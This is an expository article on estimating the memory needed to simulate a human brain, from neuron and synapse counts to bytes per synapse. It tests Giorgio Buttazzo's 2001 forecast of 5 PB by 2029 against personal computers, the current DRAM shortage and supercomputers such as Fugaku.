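# Simulating the human brain in artificial neural networks: storage requirements and projected dates

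## Counting the brain's neurons and synapses and converting them to bytes

Estimates of the computer memory needed to simulate a human brain start from counts of its neurons and synapses. Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's fast electrical signals, and a synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. Since the 1980s, researchers have multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and an assumed number of bytes per synapse, then compared the result with the memory of present or future computers. In the best-known forecast, published in 2001, the Italian computer scientist Giorgio Buttazzo assumed 10¹² neurons and 4 bytes per synapse. Anatomists know some of these inputs much better than others, and the choice of what to store for each synapse affects the estimate nearly as much as the counts do.

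When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down its output fibre. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that crosses a gap of about 20 to 40 nanometres and makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the next neuron, and activity changes their strength. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity and think it underlies learning.

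An artificial neural network is a much reduced copy of this arrangement. Each unit takes the outputs of other units, multiplies every one by a number that stands for the strength of the connection (the synaptic weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common format for a weight is a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes. In a spiking neural network the units also behave over time as neurons do, and send pulses at particular moments. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, use one of the simplest equations for such a unit:

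τ · du/dt = −u + u_rest + R · (I_syn + I_ext)

Here u is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, u_rest the voltage it drifts to without input, τ the time constant of that drift, R the membrane's resistance, I_ext a current from outside the network and I_syn the current that arrives through synapses. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and u drops to a reset value. I_syn is the sum of the effects of all incoming spikes, each scaled by the weight W of its connection. The simulation must therefore store one u per neuron and one W per synapse. Since a human brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, the number of synapses largely determines the storage required.

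### How many neurons

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces published estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981. The literature settled on 100 billion around 1991, but that figure was not based on a measurement of a whole brain. The neuroscientist Roberto Lent had already published a textbook titled *One Hundred Billion Neurons* when a postdoc in his laboratory asked him what the evidence was. In IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have and why does this matter*, he recalls that a literature search found no sound experiment, only estimates between 75 and 125 billion. He and his colleague Suzana Herculano-Houzel then informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that most of them thought the number was settled, but none could cite an original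 source.

Estimates of the brain's neuron count made by adding up separate regions depend on which regional counts are used. An entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives a total of 95 to 100 billion, with about 21 billion neurons in the neocortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), 5 to 8 billion in other parts of the forebrain, and the rest elsewhere. Herculano-Houzel shows that regional counts compiled in 1988 add up to about 85 billion, while later counts of the same regions would add up to more than 120 billion.

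These regional figures came from counting cells in samples of thinly sliced tissue and scaling up by volume. The density of neurons varies greatly from place to place, so a whole brain needs a great many samples. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator, which avoids this problem. The method dissolves a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells and leaves the nuclei floating in the liquid. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly, so a few small samples are enough to estimate the total. A dye makes every nucleus visible under a fluorescence microscope, and a marker for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, shows what fraction belonged to neurons. A few types of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applies the method to carnivores, treats these neurons as too few to affect the total.

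In 2009 Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published neuron counts for the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of causes unrelated to the nervous system. The average was 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and has only a tenth of its mass. The cerebral cortex has 82% of the mass and 16 billion neurons, and the rest of the brain has fewer than one billion. This uneven distribution matters when estimating the number of synapses.

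Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, has calculated how uncertain an average from only four brains is. From the published summary he reconstructed the individual counts as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. For a sample of four, the 95% margin of error on the average is 3.182 × 8.1 / √4, or about 13 billion, which puts the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find came from Lent's laboratory, which used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. They averaged 67.3 billion, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion that barely touches the men's. The women's brains were lighter, and correcting in proportion to weight would raise their average to 78.6 billion. Goriely doubts this correction because the heavier brains among the five women did not have more neurons. He also finds no good evidence that sex or age explains the gap, so one or both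 sets of measurements may contain undetected errors. He concludes that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has.

*Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the figure against these criticisms. It stresses the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains and also recommends that scientists use the number with caution. The difficulty explains why the sample is small, but it does not narrow the interval. The older technique of counting cells in slices provides some support for the figure. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports such counts from four Danish subjects and places the 2009 totals, excluding the cerebellum, within the normal range.

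This disagreement matters little for a memory estimate. The highest count, 99 billion neurons, is only 1.6 times the lowest, 61 billion. Of the figures still in use, only the older one of 10¹² would change a result by an order of magnitude. The number of synapses is much less certain.

### Why synapse totals run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵

Synapses are far smaller than nuclei, and anatomists need an electron microscope to see them clearly. To estimate how many a region contains, they measure its volume, find the density of synapses in small samples, and multiply. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimated the number in five young men this way. The researchers divided each hemisphere's neocortex into its four main regions and measured their volumes by laying a grid of points over slices. They then cut small blocks of tissue, stained the synapses, and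 compared pairs of extremely thin sections a known distance apart. They counted a synapse only if it appeared in one section of the pair and not in the other. This method, called the disector, keeps large synapses from being counted more often than small ones. The men had an average of 164 trillion (1.64 × 10¹⁴) neocortical synapses, with a standard deviation of 17%. Even with eight blocks per brain, sampling imprecision made up 66% of the variance, so much of the difference between the men may be due to which blocks were sampled. To check whether synapses disappear between death and preservation, the researchers tested tissue from a dog, a cow and three pigs. A two-day delay reduced the density by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant.

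A review, *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), gives nearly the same value, 0.15 × 10¹⁵, but it summarises counts of this kind and is probably not an independent check. Later sources often express the figure as a number of neurons and the connections each one has. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes a 2005 neurology article that gives about 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 connections each. Multiplying these gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ connections, which is consistent with the microscope counts.

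The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron is a cortical average, but it is sometimes applied to the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) points out that Wikipedia multiplied it by 100 billion neurons to get 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each, although Purkinje cells, also in the cerebellum, can have up to 200,000. Applying the cortical average to the 69 billion cerebellar neurons adds almost 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses without evidence. The popular figure of 10¹⁵, which Igarashi and colleagues, among others, give as the human total, comes from a similar multiplication of 100 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses.

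The low end, 10¹⁴ synapses for the entire brain, is common in textbooks, but the neocortex alone has more than that according to the 2001 count. AI Impacts estimated the total by scaling up from the neocortex, which takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are distributed like volume, or about 2.3 times as many if they are distributed like energy use, which gives a total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. The method is crude, and AI Impacts used it because it knew of no convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cortex. The poorly measured regions are therefore the brainstem, the deep structures of the forebrain, and the cerebellum, which has four fifths of the brain's neurons.

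Coverage of the cortex is also patchy. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* lists the areas examined with volume electron microscopy, which images blocks of tissue in three dimensions: the medial entorhinal cortex, some primary areas, the anterior cingulate and temporopolar cortex, and parts of the temporal lobe. Modellers fill the gaps with assumptions. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a single density everywhere, 6.6 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre. Human cortical grey matter has a volume of roughly 500 cubic centimetres, so this density implies about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex, twice the 2001 count. The article behind the BioNumbers entry gives 0.15 quadrillion synapses for the cortex and a trillion per cubic centimetre, which are consistent only if the cortex has a volume of 150 cubic centimetres rather than roughly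 500.

Estimates of synapses per neuron also diverge. According to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*, one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses. If all 16 billion cortical neurons did so, the cortex would have 4.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses. But the same article puts the number of dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses, at about 10¹⁴. The number of cortical neurons is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others.

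This evidence best supports a total of a few times 10¹⁴ synapses. With the 2001 cortical count, the total would reach 10¹⁵ only if the rest of the brain had five times as many synapses as the neocortex. The higher cortical density would bring the total closer to 10¹⁵, so 10¹⁵ is hard to rule out completely.

### From synapses to bytes

With the counts in hand, the conversion is a short formula:

bytes = neurons × synapses per neuron × bytes per synapse + neurons × bytes of state per neuron

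"Synapses per neuron" has to mean either a neuron's inputs or its outputs, because counting both would count every synapse twice, once at each end. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron for this reason, so his totals are half what the formula above gives for the same numbers.

The last term is small. A simple spiking neuron might have ten variables of 4 bytes each, which for 86 billion neurons comes to 3.4 terabytes (a terabyte is 10¹² bytes), less than 1% of the storage needed for the weights.

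A 32-bit weight records how strong a connection is, but not which neurons it connects. The wiring of a brain, as *A critique of pure learning* defines it, includes both. Conventional artificial networks record which units are connected without extra storage, because they keep their weights in a table with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit, so a weight's position identifies its connection. This works well when most units connect to most others in the neighbouring layer. It is still feasible for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, because the table has 91,204 entries and fits in 365 kilobytes. For 86 billion neurons, the table would have (86 × 10⁹)² entries, or about 7 × 10²¹. At 4 bytes each, they would fill some 30 million petabytes (a petabyte, PB, is 10¹⁵ bytes, or one million gigabytes), and with 10¹⁴ synapses only one entry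 in 74 million would be nonzero. *Cellular computation and cognition* makes the same calculation for the cortex alone, with 10¹⁰ neurons, and calls the result an absurd way to implement anything.

The alternative to a table is a list that stores only the connections that exist, recording each one's weight and the number of its target neuron. Telling N neurons apart takes log₂ N bits. Nowinski calculates 36.32 bits for 86 billion neurons, which means 37 in practice, or 5 bytes if rounded up to whole bytes. The target's address is therefore longer than a 32-bit weight. The dispute about neuron counts has little effect on the address length, since 61 billion neurons would need 36 bits and a trillion would need 40. A list that pairs a 37-bit address with a 32-bit weight takes less room than a table whenever fewer than about 46% of the possible connections exist, and the brain's fraction is tens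 of millions of times smaller than that.

The following totals use the formula with 86 billion neurons and leave out the few terabytes of neuron state.

| Stored for each synapse | Bytes | Total at 10¹⁴ synapses | Total at 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only (32 bits) | 4 | 0.40 PB | 4.0 PB |
| Weight and 37-bit target address | 8.6 | 0.86 PB | 8.6 PB |
| Weight and target address in whole bytes | 9 | 0.90 PB | 9.0 PB |
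| Weight and the addresses of both neurons | 14 | 1.4 PB | 14 PB |

At 10¹⁴ synapses, the weights alone take up 400 terabytes, and recording where each connection goes brings the total to about 900 terabytes. A program can avoid the extra storage in the last row of the table by grouping synapses by their source neuron and storing that neuron's number once for the whole group.

*Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* states that the wiring of a human brain would take 3.1 × 10²¹ bits, which is probably a million times too high. The paper's own rule is that a neuron with k links needs k · log₂ N bits for its addresses, where N is the number of neurons. With 86 billion neurons and 1,000 links each, that comes to 3.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 0.39 PB. The two figures differ only in the exponent, so the larger one is probably a slip.

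Addresses can also be shorter than 37 bits. The order of a neuron's list of targets carries no information, and an ideal code that exploited this would need about 28 bits per target for a neuron with some 1,200 targets. Connections to nearby neurons allow a larger saving, since 20 bits are enough to identify any one of the million nearest. Such savings require extra computation, and they cannot eliminate addresses entirely when the simulation has to match a particular brain, because no simple rule can reproduce its wiring.

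Each synapse may need more data than addresses. Igarashi and colleagues give each connection a delay, the time that a spike takes to arrive. A simulation with plasticity also has to track recent activity at each synapse. Nowinski, who wants a complete map rather than a running simulation, records which branch ending on each neuron takes part in the synapse, at 2 bytes per ending. With both neurons and both endings, a synapse takes 14 bytes. Adding the three coordinates of each ending makes 38, and adding the radius of each makes 46. By dropping duplicated entries, he reduces these to 9, 21 and 25. Across all his combinations of neuron counts, synapse counts and models, the totals run from 0.14 to 95 PB. None of his models includes a synaptic weight, so even the 95 PB map would need more data before anyone could run it as a simulation. The usual calculation gives each weight 32 bits by computing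 convention, but the number of bits a biological synapse needs for its strength has to be measured.

### Working memory, disk and Moore's law

A map like Nowinski's can be stored on disk, but estimates for a running simulation usually refer to working memory, or RAM, because the simulation has to look up a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires. RAM is the fast memory that a computer computes from, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Disks keep their contents and are much cheaper per byte, but fetching an item takes roughly a thousand times longer from a solid-state drive and up to a hundred thousand times longer from a spinning disk. Neurons in the cortical model of Igarashi and colleagues fire about 4 times per second on average. At that rate, simulating 10¹⁴ synapses of 9 bytes each means reading 3.6 PB for every second of simulated time. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues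 (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, name memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

To estimate when computers will have a given amount of memory, forecasters need a growth rate, and most take it from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching some 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years, which is the version people now call Moore's law. It is an observation about an industry and concerns the number of transistors on a chip, but a computer's total memory also depends on how many chips its owner is willing to pay for.

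If memory doubles every T years, growth by a factor F takes T × log₂ F years. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which take 20 years at the 1965 pace of one doubling a year and 40 years at the 1975 pace of one every two years. At the 1975 pace, the tenfold range in synapse counts, which is 3.3 doublings, shifts the projected date by between six and seven years. Storing addresses raises the requirement from 4 bytes per synapse to 9, which adds a little over two years.

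## Buttazzo's 2001 forecast: five million gigabytes by 2029

Giorgio Buttazzo, then a professor of computer engineering at the University of Pavia, published his forecast in *Artificial Consciousness*, an article in the July 2001 issue of the IEEE Computer Society magazine *Computer*. He thought it would be hazardous to answer directly when a computer might become self-aware, so he asked when one would have enough memory to match the complexity of the human brain, which he considered a necessary condition. He took his growth rate from the memory of personal computers over the previous 20 years and discussed Moore's law only later, when he answered objections.

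### The calculation

Buttazzo assumed that the brain has 10¹² neurons and that each makes 10³ synapses on average. He gave every synapse one floating-point number of 4 bytes:

10¹² × 10³ × 4 bytes = 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes = 4 million gigabytes

Buttazzo then raised the total from 4 million to 5 million gigabytes, or 5 PB, to store the neurons' outputs and other internal brain states, which he did not itemise. The extra million gigabytes is 1,000 bytes per neuron, 25 times what a simple spiking neuron with ten 4-byte variables needs. His neuron count is about 12 times the current figure, but his number of synapses per neuron is low. These errors partly cancel, and his total of 10¹⁵ synapses is at the top of the plausible range.

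For the growth of memory he plotted the RAM of a typical personal computer from 1980 to 2000 on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. RAM had grown tenfold every four years, or by a factor of 100,000 over the whole period. The line has the equation

bytes = 10^((year − 1966) / 4)

The year 1966 is where the line, extended backwards, reaches a single byte, and it has no historical meaning. The equation gives 1 megabyte for 1990 and 100 megabytes for 1998, both of which Buttazzo described as typical for their time. The plot cites no source for its values. Its axis labels change from kilobits to megabytes partway up, presumably by mistake, because the caption in the later version of the article, Buttazzo (2008), in *Artificial consciousness*, gives the unit as bytes.

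Solving the equation for the year gives

year = 1966 + 4 · log₁₀(bytes)

The logarithm of 5 × 10¹⁵ is 15.70, and four times that is 62.8. The result is 2028.8, which Buttazzo rounded to 2029.

### What moves the date

Because the equation uses the logarithm of the memory, each input contributes its own number of years:

year = 1966 + 4 · log₁₀(neurons) + 4 · log₁₀(synapses per neuron) + 4 · log₁₀(bytes per synapse)

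With Buttazzo's inputs, his equation gives 1966 + 48 + 12 + 2.4, or 2028.4, and his allowance for neuron state adds 0.4, for a total of 2028.8. A tenfold error in any input moves the date by only four years. His neuron count alone makes the date about 4.3 years too late. The following table gives the dates for other estimates of the brain's storage, and then for his 5 PB with slower memory growth from 2001 onwards.

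| Calculation | Memory | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Buttazzo's estimate | 5 PB | 2028.8 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, with the same allowance for neuron state | 0.5 PB | 2024.8 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, weight and target address (9 bytes) | 0.9 PB | 2025.8 |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, weight and target address (9 bytes) | 9 PB | 2029.8 |
| Nowinski's smallest map of the brain's synapses | 0.14 PB | 2022.6 |
| Nowinski's largest map | 95 PB | 2033.9 |
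| Full table of connections among 86 billion neurons | 30 million PB | 2055.9 |
| Buttazzo's estimate, memory doubling every 18 months | 5 PB | 2035.6 |
| Buttazzo's estimate, memory doubling every two years | 5 PB | 2047.2 |

The full table of connections would need six million times Buttazzo's memory, yet the equation delays it by only 27 years. The forecast looks robust because of its assumed growth rate, which gives a date in the 2020s or early 2030s for almost any estimate of the brain. The equation puts a typical personal computer of 2001 at 562 megabytes, so reaching 5 PB takes almost seven tenfold increases. If each takes one year longer than Buttazzo assumed, the date slips by about seven years.

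RAM in Buttazzo's plot also grew faster than Moore's law would predict. Tenfold growth in four years means a doubling every 14 to 15 months, while the article gives 18 months for the number of transistors on a chip. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the transistors on a chip by about 10,000, but the RAM in the plot grew by a factor of 100,000. The remaining factor of ten must have come from something else, such as more memory chips in each computer or more money spent on them. Continuing the trend to 2029 would require a further factor of 23 from the same source. Desktop computers have limited room for chips and their buyers have limited budgets, so this part of the growth was the least likely to last.

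### Personal computers in 2026

The equation gives 10¹⁵ bytes for 2026, so a typical personal computer should now have one petabyte of RAM. It has about 16 gigabytes. The most regular public figures come from Steam, an online computer game shop that surveys its users' machines every month. In August 2025, 41.88% of them had 16 gigabytes and almost 36.5% had 32, according to Overclock3D's *32GB is quickly becoming the new standard for PC gamers*. Overclock3D expected 32 gigabytes to become the most common size by early 2026. However, The FPS Review's *Trends from the March 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) found 16 gigabytes ahead, 40.97% to 36.62%, after the share of 32-gigabyte machines had dropped sharply within a month. The FPS Review suspects a sampling anomaly, but Techlomedia (2026) still described 16 gigabytes as the standard in early May. Gamers probably buy more memory than most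 people, so 16 gigabytes is a fair, perhaps generous, figure for a typical computer.

Buttazzo's equation predicts about 60,000 times the 16 gigabytes of memory now typical of personal computers. It assigns 16 gigabytes to late 2006, so personal computers are 19 years behind the forecast. Counting 32 gigabytes as typical would reduce the lag only slightly, since the equation assigns that amount to early 2008.

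Most of the slowdown came after 2008. Memory in new personal computers grew from 100 megabytes in 1998 to typically 2 to 4 gigabytes in 2008, doubling about every two years, which was already well short of Buttazzo's rate. Since 2008, typical memory has doubled only every six to nine years. The average from 1998 to 2026 is one doubling every 3.8 years, and at that pace a typical personal computer would hold 5 PB in the mid-2090s. Even if memory returned to Buttazzo's growth rate today, it would not reach 5 PB until 2048.

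### Why memory growth slowed

Part of the reason is that the cells in DRAM chips, which make up nearly all working memory, are getting physically harder to shrink. Each cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. For decades manufacturers fit more bits on a chip by making the cells smaller, but the capacitor must still hold enough charge to distinguish a one from a zero. As its footprint shrank, manufacturers made it taller and narrower, which makes each new generation harder to produce.

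Slower shrinking also makes memory prices fall more slowly, because the price of a bit falls mainly when a silicon wafer yields more bits for roughly the same processing cost. At Buttazzo's growth rate, memory grows by 78% a year, so the price of a bit would have to fall by 44% a year for buyers to get that growth without paying more.

Demand from ordinary users weakened too. A personal computer needs enough RAM to hold the programs and files that are open at once, and more than that does little for its owner. In *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025), the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce explained that makers of budget notebooks cannot cut memory quickly, because the processor and operating system require a certain amount. Between this minimum and the point where more memory stops helping, manufacturers choose how much to install based on price.

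The price of DRAM has risen steeply since late 2025. A chip of DDR5, the current standard DRAM for personal computers, holds 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of one chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The eight chips in a 16-gigabyte computer therefore rose from about $70 to $384. Buttazzo's 5 PB would take about 2.3 million chips, which would have cost $20 million in October 2025 and $112 million eleven months later, not including the computers to hold them.

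The cause is demand from AI data centres. Their processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest manufacturers, have moved capacity to HBM from the ordinary memory used in consumer devices. TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026) explains that memory for AI servers needs more and larger chips, so it takes up a larger share of wafer area than of the bits produced. According to the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, buyers currently get only about half the DRAM they ask for.

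Computer makers have responded by charging more and installing less memory. In March, TrendForce (2026) estimated that the price of a $900 notebook could rise by nearly 40% if manufacturers and shops kept their margins. It had predicted the previous December that high-end and mid-range models would stay close to the minimum amount of memory. IDC (2026), another market-research firm, expected basic personal computers to have meaningfully less RAM. Zuhair's *You Might Soon See 8GB Laptops Everywhere* describes a report that laptops with 8 gigabytes, the amount Buttazzo's equation gives for 2005, will become more common.

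Forecasts of how long this will last differ by about three years:

- Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to persist through 2028, as Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports from the company's July earnings call.
- SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030.
- Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026. In MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*, its chief executive puts the growth of supply in the low 20% range in each of those years.
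- The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that makes memory modules, sees no balance between supply and demand before the second half of 2028.
- TrendForce expects prices to stabilise by mid-to-late 2027 and to fall in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.
- Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas see a risk of oversupply from mid-2027, if cloud companies cut their spending while new factories open. *Micron Aktie*, an article for investors in Micron, reports their view.

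The companies that predict the longest shortage also profit from it. Micron's adjusted gross margin reached 87% in its latest full quarter, and the chairman of the computer maker Acer has accused memory manufacturers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. However, Micron's customers have acted on their expectations by signing 26 long-term agreements that include $32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments.

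Both camps expect new factories to start producing in 2027 and 2028, although Wang (2026) notes in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast capacity can grow. For the shortage to last until 2030, demand would therefore have to exceed supply even with these factories running. In September, Howell (2026) raised the possibility in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* of overcapacity once the investment has taken effect.

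The shortage puts personal computers slightly further behind Buttazzo's forecast, but it did not cause the forecast to fail, because typical memory was already many thousands of times too small before prices rose. Even if it doubled every year from now on, a typical computer would have 128 gigabytes at the end of 2029, about 1/39,000 of what he required. Micron forecasts that the total supply of memory will grow by a low-20s percentage a year, which would double it only every three to four years.

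### Supercomputers passed 5 PB in 2020

Buttazzo asked when 5 PB would be available "in a computer", but answered for a typical personal computer. Supercomputers can reach that amount decades earlier. If a conscious machine needs a certain amount of memory, the first computer with enough will probably be one of the largest in the world, so supercomputers are the better test of his date.

The first supercomputer with 5 PB of working memory was probably Fugaku, in Kobe, Japan. It took first place on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in June 2020. AnandTech's *New #1 Supercomputer* counts 158,976 processors, each of which forms a separate computer, or node, with its own memory. Fujitsu (2019) gives each node 32 GiB. A GiB is a gigabyte in binary units, about 1.074 × 10⁹ bytes, so the total is

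158,976 × 32 × 1.074 × 10⁹ bytes ≈ 5.46 × 10¹⁵ bytes

RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, lists the machine's memory as 4.85 PiB in *About Fugaku*. A PiB is the binary counterpart of the petabyte, about 1.126 × 10¹⁵ bytes, so the total is 9% more than Buttazzo's figure of 5 PB. Summit, the American machine that Fugaku displaced at the top of the list, had about 2.8 PB of DRAM.

Buttazzo's date was therefore more than eight years too late for the largest computers, although it is decades too early for personal ones. Fugaku has about six times the memory needed to store a brain's synapses, with their weights and target addresses, if there are 10¹⁴ of them. If there are 10¹⁵, it has only 60% of the memory needed, because Buttazzo's total does not include addresses.

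Supercomputer memory, like that of personal computers, grew rapidly at first and then more slowly. In 2000 the fastest machine, ASCI White at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 6 terabytes. The K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, led the ranking in 2011 and had 88,128 nodes, according to slides about Fugaku for ASCAC (2021), an advisory committee of the US Department of Energy. At 16 GiB per node, it had about 1.5 PB, some 250 times as much as ASCI White. That is a doubling every 16 to 17 months, close to Buttazzo's rate. From K to Fugaku, memory grew only 3.6-fold in almost nine years, doubling about every four and a half years. These rates are rough because they rest on three machines, but the slowdown is too large to be explained by the choice of machines.

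Faster supercomputers also no longer always have more memory. El Capitan, which reached first place in November 2024, has about 5.4 PB, no more than Fugaku. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is slower but has about 20 PB, roughly half of it in HBM. An AI data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, would have a similar amount, with 19 PB of HBM at 192 gigabytes per accelerator. The AI demand for memory that keeps personal computers at 16 gigabytes has helped to put several times Buttazzo's total into single buildings.

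### Networks, disks and the end of Moore's law

Buttazzo anticipated some of these objections. He noted that critics could object that personal computers are not the most advanced machines, or that a network of computers could supply the same memory, as could virtual memory, which uses disk space as if it were RAM. He replied that different numbers would not change the principle of the calculation and could move the date forward by only a few years.

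His own equation does not support that reply. Pooling the memory of a thousand computers divides the amount each must hold by 1,000 and brings the date forward by 12 years. Pooling a million brings it forward by 24 years, to late 2004. Fugaku has as much memory as 318,000 computers with 16 GiB each, which would bring the date forward by 22 years. If networks count, the date depends on how many computers someone is willing to buy and connect, which no trend in a single computer's memory can determine.

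A network of this kind slows access to memory on other nodes. Each Fugaku node reads its own memory at 1,024 gigabytes per second. Its network connection carries 70 gigabytes per second, about a fifteenth of that rate, through ten ports with two lanes of 28 gigabits per second each. The designers reduced the slowdown by letting any processor directly access any memory in the system, with a delay of less than a microsecond. A simulation spread over so many nodes still has to limit how much data its parts exchange.

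Virtual memory slows the simulation far more. Fugaku's main disk storage holds about 150 PB, thirty times Buttazzo's requirement. If neurons fire four times per second, as in the cortical model of Igarashi and colleagues, a simulation with 10¹⁵ weights of 4 bytes must read 16 PB for every simulated second. Fugaku's memory can deliver 163 PB per second, according to Fujitsu's specification, so reading the weights would take a tenth of a second under ideal conditions. Disk storage that delivers one terabyte per second would need almost four and a half hours.

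This rules out disks for most purposes, but less clearly for Buttazzo's. Later in the same article he argues that processing speed should not affect the results of a computation, and that a brain with slower neurons might still be self-aware. On that view, a very slow simulation would meet his condition, and disk space would be the relevant quantity. A computer with a hundred times as much disk space as RAM would meet the condition eight years earlier. Buttazzo does not explain why the condition should apply to RAM in particular.

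Buttazzo gave the most space to the objection that Moore's law would end. Chip companies expected it to hold for another 15 to 20 years, until transistors were only a few atoms across, so he asked whether progress would stop around 2020. This was a serious problem for a forecast of 2029. His equation gives a personal computer 32 terabytes in 2020, and 5 PB is 158 times as much, so more than two of the seven tenfold increases would have to come after conventional chips might have stopped improving.

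Buttazzo took his answer from the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who had observed that computing power was growing exponentially, through a succession of technologies, long before the integrated circuit of 1958. On their account, each technology arrived when the previous one reached its limits. Moore's law described the fifth, and a sixth would probably follow. Buttazzo named three-dimensional chips, optical computing and quantum computing as candidates.

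This argument has two weaknesses. It concerns computing power, while the forecast depends on memory, and the two have not grown at the same rate. It also assumes that growth continues until a technology reaches its physical limit. Growth in personal computer memory slowed more than a decade before 2020, while manufacturers were still making transistors smaller, and no successor technology took over.

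Of his three candidates, three-dimensional chips have gone furthest in memory. One example is HBM, which makes up all of Fugaku's working memory. It makes memory faster and more compact, but it has not restored the fall in the price of a bit. Newer generations of HBM even need more wafers for the same number of bits, according to Micron's chief executive. A more direct successor would be 3D DRAM, in which the memory cells are layered. IT之家's *美光：2027 年存储芯片已有 75% 库存售罄* reports that Micron expects 3D DRAM to attract attention in the market in 2028 or 2029 and to come into wider use in 2030 or 2031, with heat still a major technical problem. If that schedule holds, 3D DRAM will become common just after 2029, the year of Buttazzo's forecast.

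### The later versions of the forecast

Buttazzo published the argument again in 2008, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The neuron and synapse counts, the 5 million gigabytes, the equation and the 2029 date are unchanged. So is the statement that RAM had grown tenfold every four years "during the last 20 years", although seven more years had passed. The equation gives 32 gigabytes for 2008, about ten times what new personal computers had, so RAM was already growing more slowly than the equation predicted.

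The changes are mostly in the commentary. The 2001 article mentions that the film *Terminator 2* sets its war between humans and machines in 2029, but only in a passage on science fiction. In 2008 Buttazzo remarks on the coincidence with his own result. He is also more definite about Moore's law, writing that it will not hold in the future because it does not apply to technologies other than silicon, but that computing power will probably keep growing exponentially for many years. He still thinks that networks or disks could bring the date forward by only a few years. In the conclusion, he links the forecast to the "technological singularity", which he describes as the point at which computers reach the complexity of the human brain, and reports that many scientists expect it around 2030.

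In *Rise of artificial general intelligence* (2023), Buttazzo asks whether 2029 is still realistic. He cites progress in AI and a graph, based on the work of Moravec and Kurzweil, in which AI reaches human-level intelligence around 2030. He says technical weaknesses, attacks on AI systems and regulation could delay this until between 2040 and 2050. The article does not calculate memory requirements or compare the old equation with current computers.

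The article also lists Buttazzo's 2001 paper among the works that predicted the singularity for about 2030, and defines the singularity as machines matching human intelligence in all activities. The 2001 calculation only gave a date for a certain amount of memory. The rest depended on progress in neural-network theory and brain science, which Buttazzo wrote at the time was impossible to estimate precisely.

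## Moravec and Kurzweil: brain-equivalent computers by the 2020s

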